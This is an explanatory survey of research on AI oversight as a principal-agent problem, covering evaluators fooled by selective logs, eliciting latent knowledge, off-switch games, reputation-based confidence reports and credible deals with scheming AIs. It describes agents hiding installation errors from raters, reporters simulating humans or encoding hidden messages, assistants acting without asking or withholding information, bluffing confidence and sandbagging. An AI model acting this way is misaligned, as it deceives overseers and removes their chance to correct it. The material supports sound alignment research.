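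In another example, silence in the log can mean success. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. The normal log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, but the agent can produce a longer log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and the long log for a successful installation carries a penalty of 1. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let the evaluator assume that it is there. Below 30%, the agent learns to produce the long log.

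These failures would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, because the ratings would then match the system's true average performance. Similarly, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows an AI assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they observe. But an evaluator who knew how the system behaves would have little need to judge it from its logs. Calibrated beliefs can also be vague. An evaluator who knows that an assistant hides half its failures still can't tell which of the logs that show no failure conceal one.

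### When better modeling of the evaluator helps

The training software in these examples is built on the false assumption that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues ask how much the software could learn if it were given the evaluator's exact beliefs after each observation. The evaluator's choices would then reveal the average value of the possibilities behind each observation. The value of a course of events is the sum of a value for each state the system passes through. The software can work out these sums for every possible course of events, up to a constant, if no other set of such sums would give the same averages.

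The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the choices show only that their values average 11. Both could be worth 11, or success with errors showing could be worth 1 and success with errors hidden 21. Software that assigned the second pair of values would teach the agent to hide errors, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

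The NumPy example passes the test. A log with no mention of NumPy is still ambiguous, but the agent reaches some of the same states in other runs with clear logs, and those runs rule out any other set of values.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of these examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they gave to the software. Standard training produced the best behavior in none of them, and the corrected training produced it in three. The exception was a version of the CUDA example in which the evaluator's choices leave the values ambiguous. One of the three successes was luck, because the same ambiguity was present there.

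When the evaluator's choices do determine the values, a slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values. But real evaluators differ from one another, their errors are less regular than the model assumes, and they don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated task. Lang and colleagues also show that some values consistent with an evaluator's choices can lead to worse behavior than standard training does.

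One suggestion is to combine a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones, which resembles the random inspections that make penalties practical. Another is to let the evaluator ask the system about what they couldn't see, but the evaluator then needs a reason to trust the answers, which is the original problem.

### Asking a system what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

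Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal calculations. The developers add a reporter, which reads these calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't judge.

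Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Both report that the diamond is gone if the theft is obvious, but only the direct translator reports tampering that people can't see.

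The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training rewards them equally on those cases. Where people make mistakes, training rewards the human simulator more. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases in a way the reporter can predict, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

The two-state argument applies here even though the reporter has no private gain from a false answer, so removing the conflict of interest isn't enough to secure honest reports. When both reporters earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on other factors, such as which is simpler to learn. Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce the direct translator in practice, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to understand the situation. But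 they want a method that works even in the worst case they can think of, and they don't want to rely on installing more cameras, since a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool them all.

### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found a counterexample to each main family of proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most proposals tried to reward some difference between the two reporters other than their answers in the training cases.

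Two situations can produce identical video even though the diamond is in place in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video doesn't change. But a reporter can earn this reward by using that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible. It then describes that situation, whether or not it is the real one.

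Another idea is to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the situation changes only slightly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two thefts, while the human simulator's answer switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe." The penalty might therefore favor honesty. But the developers have to measure how much the situation changed by how much the predictor's internal state changed, and the two may not correspond. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in what the state represents.

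Other proposals reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with a task, but the reporter can hide a code in its phrasing or in its answers to questions people are unsure about. Developers could instead penalize a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state, but a reporter sometimes needs less of that state to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true.

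These proposals escape the basic indistinguishability argument because they let the developers observe more than the reporter's answers. The counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter could pass the additional tests too, but not that training would produce one. Several rely on pessimistic assumptions about which kind of reporter is easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

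### What training on answers can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the agent considers most likely. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he is honest when he follows them, even in the 1% of cases where they mislead him.

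Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty if the evaluator can see the truth. If an infallible video review checks every call, a referee does best by reporting his best guess. Random errors by the evaluator need not change this. If the evaluator misjudges 10% of answers at random, a correct answer still earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one only 10%.

Predictable errors are much more damaging than unpredictable ones. Suppose an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect always misses a certain kind of bug. A system that learns this will get more reward by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that does as well as possible under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly.

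The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out a method that favors honest systems for some other reason, for example by examining their internal calculations. The "impossibility" in the title therefore means that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest system. The model understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables.

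Friedl and colleagues also point out that training for honesty is a different task from designing a mechanism. A mechanism takes the agent's aims as given and rewards honest reports when the agent makes them. An auctioneer, for example, learns how much a bidder values an object by selling it to the winner. AI developers want training to shape the system's aims so that it will answer honestly later, when nobody rewards or penalizes the answer. The two-state argument limits both tasks, but a developer, unlike an auctioneer, can also hope that the system will generalize in the right way.

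*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to steer this generalization. The method varies the quality of oversight during training, tells a language model how good it is each time, and then asks the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. It draws on earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It would work if the model learned that better evaluators come closer to the truth and extended that pattern beyond the evaluators used in training. But the model could fit the same training answers by learning to imitate a somewhat better human evaluator, who would still miss the facts that those evaluators couldn't see.

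Researchers can also look for signs of knowledge in a model's other behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses and measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The best models' stated probabilities retain over 90%, and weak models' retain much less. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a simple question, but the method measures only whether a model's responses agree with one another, so it would miss knowledge that influenced none of them.

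*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The researchers ask a model for a probability, separately ask it to choose an action, and compare both with the known true state. If the action helps predict the truth even after they account for the stated probability, the model acted on information that its report left out. A car inspector who gives every car a 70% chance of being sound, but buys only the good ones, would fail this test. To apply the result to questions they can't check, the researchers have to assume that the model reports the same way on those questions.

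## Shared goals do not remove the problem when each side sees only part

In the limiting case of a payoff split, the agent has no private gain and receives the same payoff as the principal. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. The agent never gains by making the principal worse off, but it may still act without permission or hide information, because each of them knows things that the other doesn't.

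### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering a single action. It can take the action at once, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. Only the human knows how good the action would be. Both receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the action doesn't happen.

Suppose the action is shipping the product from the shipping case, but now the human knows its condition and the robot knows only that 70% of products are sound. The robot expects a payoff of 1 from shipping at once and 0 from shutting down. If it waits, the human allows only sound products to ship, and both expect 7. Waiting is never worse than acting at once or shutting down, because the human picks the better of the action's payoff and 0 in every state. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks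 good and bad outcomes are both possible.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain of the payoff has nothing to learn from the human's decision, and if the human might decide wrongly, it does better by disabling the switch. The same can be true of an uncertain robot if the human makes enough mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot expects 7 − 13e from waiting, so it should wait as long as e is below about 46%. But if it is 95% sure that the product is sound, it expects 8.5 from shipping at once and 9.5 − 10.5e from waiting, so it should wait only if e is below about 10%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a balance, because a robot that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational human switch it off, and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

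Asking must also carry no penalty. The robot that is 95% sure gains only 1 by consulting a human who never errs, so it would ship without asking if the penalty were greater than 1. The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows.

### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything. The human and an AI assistant each see only part of the state. As before, the assistant can act, shut down, or wait for the human to decide. The human makes no mistakes, asking does not reduce the payoff, and both parties know the probabilities and payoffs.

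Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. This standard is much weaker than dominance, because each policy only has to be a best response to the other. The best pair is always an equilibrium, but the two parties could also end up in a worse one.

In their main example, the human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has code that would do it. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

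| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so she refuses. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before. On version 2.0, the result doesn't change because she would have approved either kind of code. On version 1.0, the legacy code she previously refused now runs and earns 3. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

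Always asking isn't an equilibrium here. Given the human's answers, asking about legacy code yields a payoff of 0 or −1, which averages −1/2. The assistant would do better to shut down, which yields 0, or to run the code, which yields 1 on average.

The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. When it runs legacy code on version 2.0, she would have stopped it if she had known what it was about to do. By definition, she can't get a higher average payoff in this game. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything she cares about, and an assistant that acts without asking gives her no chance to object.

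### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues call a party's observations redundant if they would add nothing to what the other party already knows about the state. If the assistant's observations are redundant, some best pair of policies has it always defer to the human, and if the human's are redundant, some best pair has it never defer. For one side's observations to be redundant in the File Deletion Game, either the human would have to see the type of code or the assistant would have to see the version number. Either way, the code would run only where it works, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

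This explains the result of the original off-switch game, where the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. It also extends that result to cases where the better-informed party doesn't know the whole state.

It would be natural to expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more, but this isn't always true. In another version of the game, there are three operating systems and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

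| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking every time. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, she also approves on version 1.1. The assistant should now run type A code without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked.

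Running type A code without asking changes the outcome only when the human would have refused. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1, so overriding her gains 1 on version 1.0 and loses 2 on version 1.1. If she sees the whole number, she refuses only on version 1.0, so overriding her gains 1.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In a third example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks before fixing them unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. So better information for the principal, or worse information for the agent, doesn't guarantee more oversight.

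### Adding messages

The obvious remedy is to let the assistant describe what it has seen. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant can say "legacy" or "modern" and then wait for the human's decision. The human approves only code that works on her system, and the average payoff is 2. In general, if the assistant can send everything it has seen, always deferring is optimal, because the human then has all of the assistant's information as well as her own. If the human can instead send everything she has seen, the assistant never needs to defer.

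Extra messages never lower the best possible payoff, since the two parties can ignore them. But Garber and colleagues show that when the assistant can send only a few different messages, adding one more may make it defer less. In the example they use to prove this, the assistant could in fact do equally well by always deferring. Small changes to their numbers break the tie. Suppose there are three types of code and four types of machine, with all twelve combinations equally likely:

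| Human's machine | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The assistant sees only the code and the human sees only the machine. The best policy for the assistant depends on how many different messages it can send:

| Available messages | Best policy for the assistant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
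| One, which conveys nothing | Ask about all code | 2.50 |
| Two | Name code A or B and ask, but run code C without asking | 3.25 |
| Three | Name the code and always ask | 3.58 |

With only one message, the human can't tell the codes apart, so she approves only on machine 4. With two messages, the assistant could ask about every code by using one message for both A and C, but this averages 3.17, slightly less than running C without asking. Confusing A with B can lose 10, while running C on the wrong machine loses only 2, so the assistant uses one message for A and the other for B. If code C is much more common than the others and the payoffs change to match, the assistant might almost never ask.

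A small improvement in communication can therefore reduce human control even though it raises the payoff. A principal who wants the assistant to always ask must either give it enough messages to report everything it has seen or accept a lower payoff.

### Agreeing on what the messages mean

Sharing a payoff removes the motive to deceive, but truthful reporting still isn't dominant, because the principal may interpret the messages in reverse, as in the shipping case. If that happened in the File Deletion Game, an honest report followed by waiting would bring an average of −1.5, while swapping the two words would bring 2.

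If the human instead commits to taking the words literally, the assistant's strictly optimal choice is to report honestly and then wait. With legacy code, it expects 1.5 from an honest report, 1 from running the code without asking, and −0.5 from calling the code modern. With modern code, it expects 2.5 from an honest report, 0 from running the code without asking, and −2.5 from calling the code legacy.

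Without such a commitment, the two parties may also settle on a babbling equilibrium, in which the human ignores all messages and they get only 7/4, the same as if no messages were sent.

The best pair of policies may also be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given average payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. They therefore also study a simpler human, who decides from her own observations and infers nothing from being asked. The assistant's best reply to her is easy to compute. In the File Deletion Game she gives the same answers as before, so the assistant still runs legacy code without asking. In another of their examples, the average payoff is 1/3 if this simpler human sees the state in detail and 1/2 if she sees it less clearly, so an assistant that shared her goals would prefer that she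 see less.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons and colleagues study this incentive. They say an assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that leaves her less informed than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff.

They prove that if the human is rational and the assistant knows nothing she doesn't, at least one best pair of strategies involves no interference. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected payoff is −0.5, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, for an average payoff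 of 0.5, so the assistant turns logging on. An assistant trained on her ratings might instead hide its errors, as in the earlier CUDA example.

The assistant may have to interfere if it has private information and no other way to convey it. Suppose the human asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If five versions are available and one is compatible, a human who sees the full list has a 20% chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the other four, she is certain to choose correctly. She can take the list at face value without knowing that the assistant edited it.

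The human can't tell from a short list whether the assistant removed only the incompatible versions or left some out for a worse reason. But Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can send the human everything it has seen. It can show her the full list and tell her which versions are compatible. A principal that lets the assistant communicate this way can therefore forbid such editing without lowering the best possible payoff.

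The proof starts with a best pair in which the assistant sometimes hides information. If the assistant stops hiding information, a human who knows what it has seen can work out when it would have hidden something and what she would have seen instead. She can then act as she would have before, so the payoff is at least as high.

If the human knows the assistant's policy, a filtered list may not leave her less informed overall. She no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, but she learns which of the available versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore propose a second definition of interference, which compares the assistant's entire policies instead of single actions. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference in this broader sense.

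These results assume that the human does whatever the best pair requires, including choosing something she doesn't want in order to send a signal. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors. She slightly prefers one brand of processor, and getting it is worth 1 to her. Later, the assistant will choose for her between a machine with an ordinary processor and one with a graphics processor, and the right choice will be worth 10. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and each possibility is equally likely.

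If the assistant describes the first two computers accurately, she picks her favorite brand and gets a payoff of 1. The assistant then has to guess which computer to choose later, which adds 5 on average. If it falsely describes one of the first two as having a graphics processor, her choice reveals the preference it needs to know for the later choice. She gets her favorite brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, so the average total is 10.5 instead of 6. She could achieve the same without deception by using her first choice as a code for her preference, but the two would have to agree on the code in advance. The incentive to deceive disappears if they can tell each other everything they know.

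An assistant may also withhold information because people make mistakes, even when it has no private information. Emmons and colleagues consider a person choosing between two settings for a command, who makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The better setting is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. With a full manual, she learns the exact values and chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1. With a short summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she treats the difference as the average, 4, and chooses correctly 98% of the time. Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that shares her goals gives her the summary. If she were much more prone to error, the manual would be better, because she would benefit more from knowing when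 the difference was large.

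## Repeated dealings and believable promises

The cases so far have mostly involved a principal and an agent who deal with each other once. If they deal repeatedly, the principal can compare each report with earlier ones, and the agent has future business to lose. Either might make up for an inspection the principal can't carry out.

### Comparing one report with the next

*Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies an electric utility whose customers have solar panels. The meter shows only what a household used minus what its panels produced. The utility wants to charge for everything the household used, because most solar households have no battery and still depend on the grid. It asks each household for its total use, and the household can report any figure at or above the meter reading.

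In the simplest version, the household uses the same amount D in each of T rounds. The meter shows D with detection probability p and otherwise shows zero. The household pays for the amount it reports. From the second round on, it also pays a penalty equal to the penalty rate r times the difference between its current and previous reports. An honest household reports D every time and never pays a penalty.

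The utility can't prove that a report of zero is false when the meter also shows zero. The household gets into trouble only when the meter later shows D, because it must then raise its report and pay for the jump. Three strategies matter:

- *Honest till end*: report D in every round.
- *Lying till busted*: report zero until the meter first shows D, then report D in every later round.
- *Lying till end*: report zero whenever the meter shows zero.

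Wu and colleagues prove that the household is honest throughout if and only if r is at least

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / (p − p(1 − p)^(T − 1)).

Suppose p is 0.6, there are five rounds, and the household uses 100 units in each. If the meter shows zero in the first round, a household that reports zero saves 100 in that round and in each later round until the meter exposes it. On average, there are 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.65 such later rounds, so the household saves about 165 in total. The chance that the meter exposes it in the last four rounds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97.4%, and it then pays 100r. Honesty is therefore best if the expected penalty, 97.4r, is at least 165, which means a penalty rate r of at least about 1.69.

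Lower rates produce other behavior:

| Penalty rate when p = 0.6 and T = 5 | Household's best strategy |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | Lying till end |
| 0.83 to 1 | Lying till busted, but lying again in the last round if possible |
| 1 to 1.69 | Lying till busted |
| 1.69 or more | Honest till end |

The first lie is the hardest to deter because it contradicts no earlier report. Once the household has reported 100, a new spell of lying brings two penalties, one when its report falls and one when it rises again. If many rounds remain, the spell lasts 1/0.6 = 1.67 rounds on average, so a penalty rate of half that, 0.83, is enough to deter it. A lie in the last round brings only one penalty, so the rate has to be at least 1.

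The required rate falls from 2.33 with two rounds to 1.69 with five, and approaches 1/p = 1.67 as the number of rounds grows. This limit is also the required rate for a single lie that the utility can prove with probability p, since the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the detection probability. Repetition lets the utility use a contradiction between reports as evidence when it can't prove that any one report is false, but it doesn't lower the required rate below this limit. The utility still needs the meter to reveal the truth sometimes. If p is 0.1, the required rate over five rounds is 11.9, and if p is 0, no rate works.

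The mechanism also depends on the household's use staying roughly constant, although Wu and colleagues extend it to cases where use varies within a known range. The mechanism wouldn't help in the shipping case, where one product may be sound and the next flawed, so even an honest agent's reports would change. A household that has been lying also has to pay a penalty to start telling the truth. If it reported zero last time and the meter shows zero again, it does best to keep lying, however high the rate is.

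If the meter never shows the household's full use, no finite rate produces complete honesty. Suppose the reading is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the true amount. Over five rounds, a rate of 11.9 is enough to make the household report at least 90% of its use, but guaranteeing 99% takes a rate of about 124.

Wu and colleagues also consider households that split a shared cost in proportion to their reports. With 20 households, a total cost equal to their total use, and the same p and T as before, honesty is an equilibrium at a rate of 1.69. It is a dominant strategy only at 2.82 or more, because a household that tells the truth while the others lie pays a much larger share of the cost.

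### Reputation in the Confidence Game

In many relationships, the only penalty for a misleading report is the loss of future business. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask in *The Confidence Game* whether this penalty is enough to make an AI agent state its confidence honestly.

A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an agent a fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. If she delegates the task, she pays the fee even if the agent fails. She sees how well the agent does only on the tasks she delegates. She doesn't know the agent's ability or its type, which is either honest (it always tells the truth) or strategic (it cares only about fees).

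In the paper's numerical example, the agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and the user wants to delegate if the chance of success is above 60%. Tasks are easy 80% of the time for an able agent and 20% of the time for a less able one.

In the last period, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so if the user delegates only after a high report, it reports high confidence in every task. The user may still delegate, because some high reports come from honest agents and some of the strategic agents' tasks are easy. If half of all tasks are easy, delegating after a high report is worthwhile as long as she thinks the agent is at least 44% likely to be honest.

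With two periods, honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the first period either. If the user expects honesty, she assumes that every high report comes from an easy task and attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task will therefore report high confidence, because it can collect the fee and fail without losing her trust. An honest low report would earn no fee and make the agent look less able. If she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able, a low report lowers this to 20% and a high report raises it to 80%.

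Arghal and colleagues solve only the two-period game, but part of their argument also applies to the middle of a longer one. If the user expects honesty, she learns nothing new about the agent from the result of the task, so the agent's future business depends on its report and not on whether the task was easy. Each report is then worth the same to the agent whether the task was easy or hard. As in the earlier case of two states that look the same to the principal, the agent can be honest about both kinds of task only if it is indifferent between a high report and a low one. This requires a low report to bring extra future business worth exactly the fee the agent gives up by making it.

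### How much bluffing a reputation prevents

The risk of losing the user's trust can still reduce bluffing in the first period, but it does so less when the agent has a better reputation. Suppose half of all agents are able, the user delegates only after high reports, and the agent values the first fee at less than 85% of the second. In equilibrium, a strategic agent that the user thinks is 70% likely to be honest bluffs on about 33% of its hard tasks. At 80%, it bluffs on about 55%. Above about 88%, it bluffs on all of them, because the user would still trust it after a failure.

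In these examples, making the agent more patient leads the user to forgive failures more often but doesn't reduce the bluffing. The user forgives 41% of failures if the first fee is worth half as much to the agent as the second, and 71% if it is worth a quarter as much. These rates keep an agent with a hard task indifferent between bluffing and honesty.

A strategic agent may also hide its confidence in an easy task, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority. This requires her to treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which is implausible when honest agents are common.

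### The assumptions behind the result

The agent's fee doesn't depend on whether it succeeds, and the user can only decide whether to delegate. She can't use the methods described earlier, which pay the agent for success or score its stated confidence against the result.

The result for the first period also assumes that the user and the agent don't end up in a last-period equilibrium when another would be better for both. Arghal and colleagues construct an example without this assumption in which honesty is possible. The two fees are worth the same to the agent, and the user delegates in the second period only if the agent reported low confidence in the first. The agent then earns one fee whichever report it makes, so it does equally well by lying or being honest. But after a high report, the user doesn't hire the agent in the second period, even though hiring it would benefit them both.

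The indifference argument also assumes that the user's later decisions depend only on what she believes about the agent. Without this assumption, she could treat a confident failure more harshly than a confident success, even if she thought the failure was bad luck. Dropping the assumption isn't enough to make honesty an equilibrium in the two-period game, because in the last period she would still hire an agent she considered worth hiring.

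A binding commitment would change this. Suppose the user commits to hiring the agent in the second period unless it fails after a high report in the first. The first fee is worth 1 to the agent and the second is worth 2. With a hard task, the agent expects 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3 from bluffing and 2 from honesty. With an easy task, it expects 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 from honesty and 2 from a low report. Honesty in the first period is strictly better in both cases. But if the agent is honest and fails after a high report, the user will think it was unlucky and probably able, and will want to hire it again, so the agent has no reason to believe her threat unless it is binding.

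### Making offers that an AI system can believe

Promises of payment raise the same problem. In the shipping case, the principal could get honest reports by paying slightly more than 4 for each confirmed flaw. If the agent thinks there is only a 25% chance that the principal will pay, the principal has to promise 16. A principal that keeps this promise expects 7 − 0.3 × 16 = 2.2, compared with almost 5.8 if the agent trusts it. If the agent thinks the chance is below 20%, the principal does better to make no offer and ship everything.

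An AI system has unusually good reasons to doubt an offer, because its developer controls much of what it sees and remembers and often tests it in invented situations. This doubt matters for proposals to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their developers' goals. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals in which a system agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed period, and people compensate it later if they can verify that it complied. Peter Salib, a law professor interviewed in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, argues that a system with no cooperative options is left with only uncooperative ones.

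Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* lists some basic trust in people among the conditions for such a deal, since otherwise they would have to offer too much. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and a later essay, Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, suggests three ways for developers to earn that trust:

- *No deception about deals.* The developer lists the situations in which it might want to make a real offer, such as paying a system to reveal its goals or to stop hiding its abilities. It then never lies in those situations or stages fake versions of them.
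- *An honesty string.* The developer chooses a particular piece of text and never lies to a system when that text is present. It blocks outside users from including the text in their messages.
- *Compensation.* The developer promises to make up for any harm that a system suffers by helping people, especially if someone deceived it. The developer saves the system and relevant records so that people can work out later what they owe.

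All three allow safety tests. A developer can still stage fake opportunities to seize power, for example, because these don't resemble an offer of payment. But a developer sometimes needs to test a system on every plausible input, including false offers. Redwood Research would then have the developer warn the system that it may see false offers, which means the developer can no longer make that system a credible offer.

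*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, turns these ideas into detailed rules for a hypothetical AI company. It replaces the single string with a pair of markers, and the company promises not to lie in any statement between them. Only designated staff may use the markers. The company trains its systems to recognize them, filters them out of other people's messages, and logs every known use. A compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter, and the company promises not to retaliate against employees who expose violations.

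The company also has to prevent confusion about the policy. If researchers could convince a system that another company had made a different promise of honesty, the system might reasonably doubt the real promise too. The draft therefore forbids false offers of cooperation to any system that doesn't know the policy or is confused about it, unless the system must withstand every possible input.

The draft is much weaker on compensation. The company says only that it intends to compensate its systems if doing so wouldn't significantly harm its other interests. Forethought also hasn't worked out which commitments would be firm or how the company could change them, and says a real policy would need to be clear on both.

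### Why a fake offer might be more attractive

*Strategy-stealing argument against AI dealmaking* raises an objection to all such offers. For any honest offer, the developer could make a fake one that looks the same to the AI system, by forging the contract or training the system on invented records of earlier payments. The system would behave the same way, and the developer would keep the money. A rational developer would therefore never make a real offer. A system that understood this would not believe any offer, so fake offers would fail too.

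In the shipping case, if the agent believes the offer, the principal ends up with almost 5.8 when the offer is honest and 7 when it is fake. If the agent expects every offer to be fake, the principal gets only 1, even if it intended to pay. This reverses the usual reporting problem, because the principal now has the private information and the agent can't check what the principal says.

The conclusion depends on the system being certain that the developer cares only about cost. If it thinks half of such offers are genuine, a promise of slightly more than 8 per confirmed flaw is enough, and an honest principal expects about 4.6. Some developers may want to keep their word for moral reasons, which Redwood Research points out can make an honesty policy more credible. Distrust then makes deals more expensive, but rules them out only when trust is very low.

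A fake offer may also hurt the principal later, because future systems might find out about it. In the shipping case, cheating saves the principal about 1.2 per product, while losing the agent's trust costs it 4.8 per product. Suppose the next system will inspect as many products as the current one and will believe no offers if it learns of the fraud. The principal then does better to pay if the chance of discovery is above 25%. But the risk of discovery doesn't deter a developer that expects to make no more deals, and the developer has a lot of control over what later systems learn about its past.

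It is harder to settle whether a convincing fake is possible. Public promises can prompt a lot of independent discussion, which future systems will encounter in their training data. Redwood Research and Forethought both think advanced systems may be able to tell real discussion from invented discussion. Forethought's draft also has the company include internal records of how it applied the policy, and forbids it to remove examples of its own violations.

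But a developer can try a forgery on many copies of a system and keep the version that works best. Letting the system search the internet makes forgery harder, but a determined developer could pause the system after each search and invent a suitable result. Cryptography doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Redwood Research knows of no method that would let a language model verify a secret key without outside tools, and the developer could tamper with those tools.

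Another response is to choose deals that require less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions one example, getting a system to stop deliberately underperforming on tasks whose results are easy to check. The developer could check the work and pay soon afterward. If the developer pays in advance, the system doesn't have to trust a promise of later payment, although it still needs to know that the payment is real. The developer then takes the risk that the system won't do its part.

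### What a binding commitment would settle

AI systems aren't legal persons, so they can't enforce a contract themselves. Redwood Research discusses a proposal to set up a foundation whose trustees would make contracts and hold payments on a system's behalf. Nardo favors a scheme, based on an idea from law professor Gabriel Weil, in which people can enforce promises made to AI systems. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests this may be more credible than giving AI systems the right to sue, since they might not trust human courts to rule against humans.

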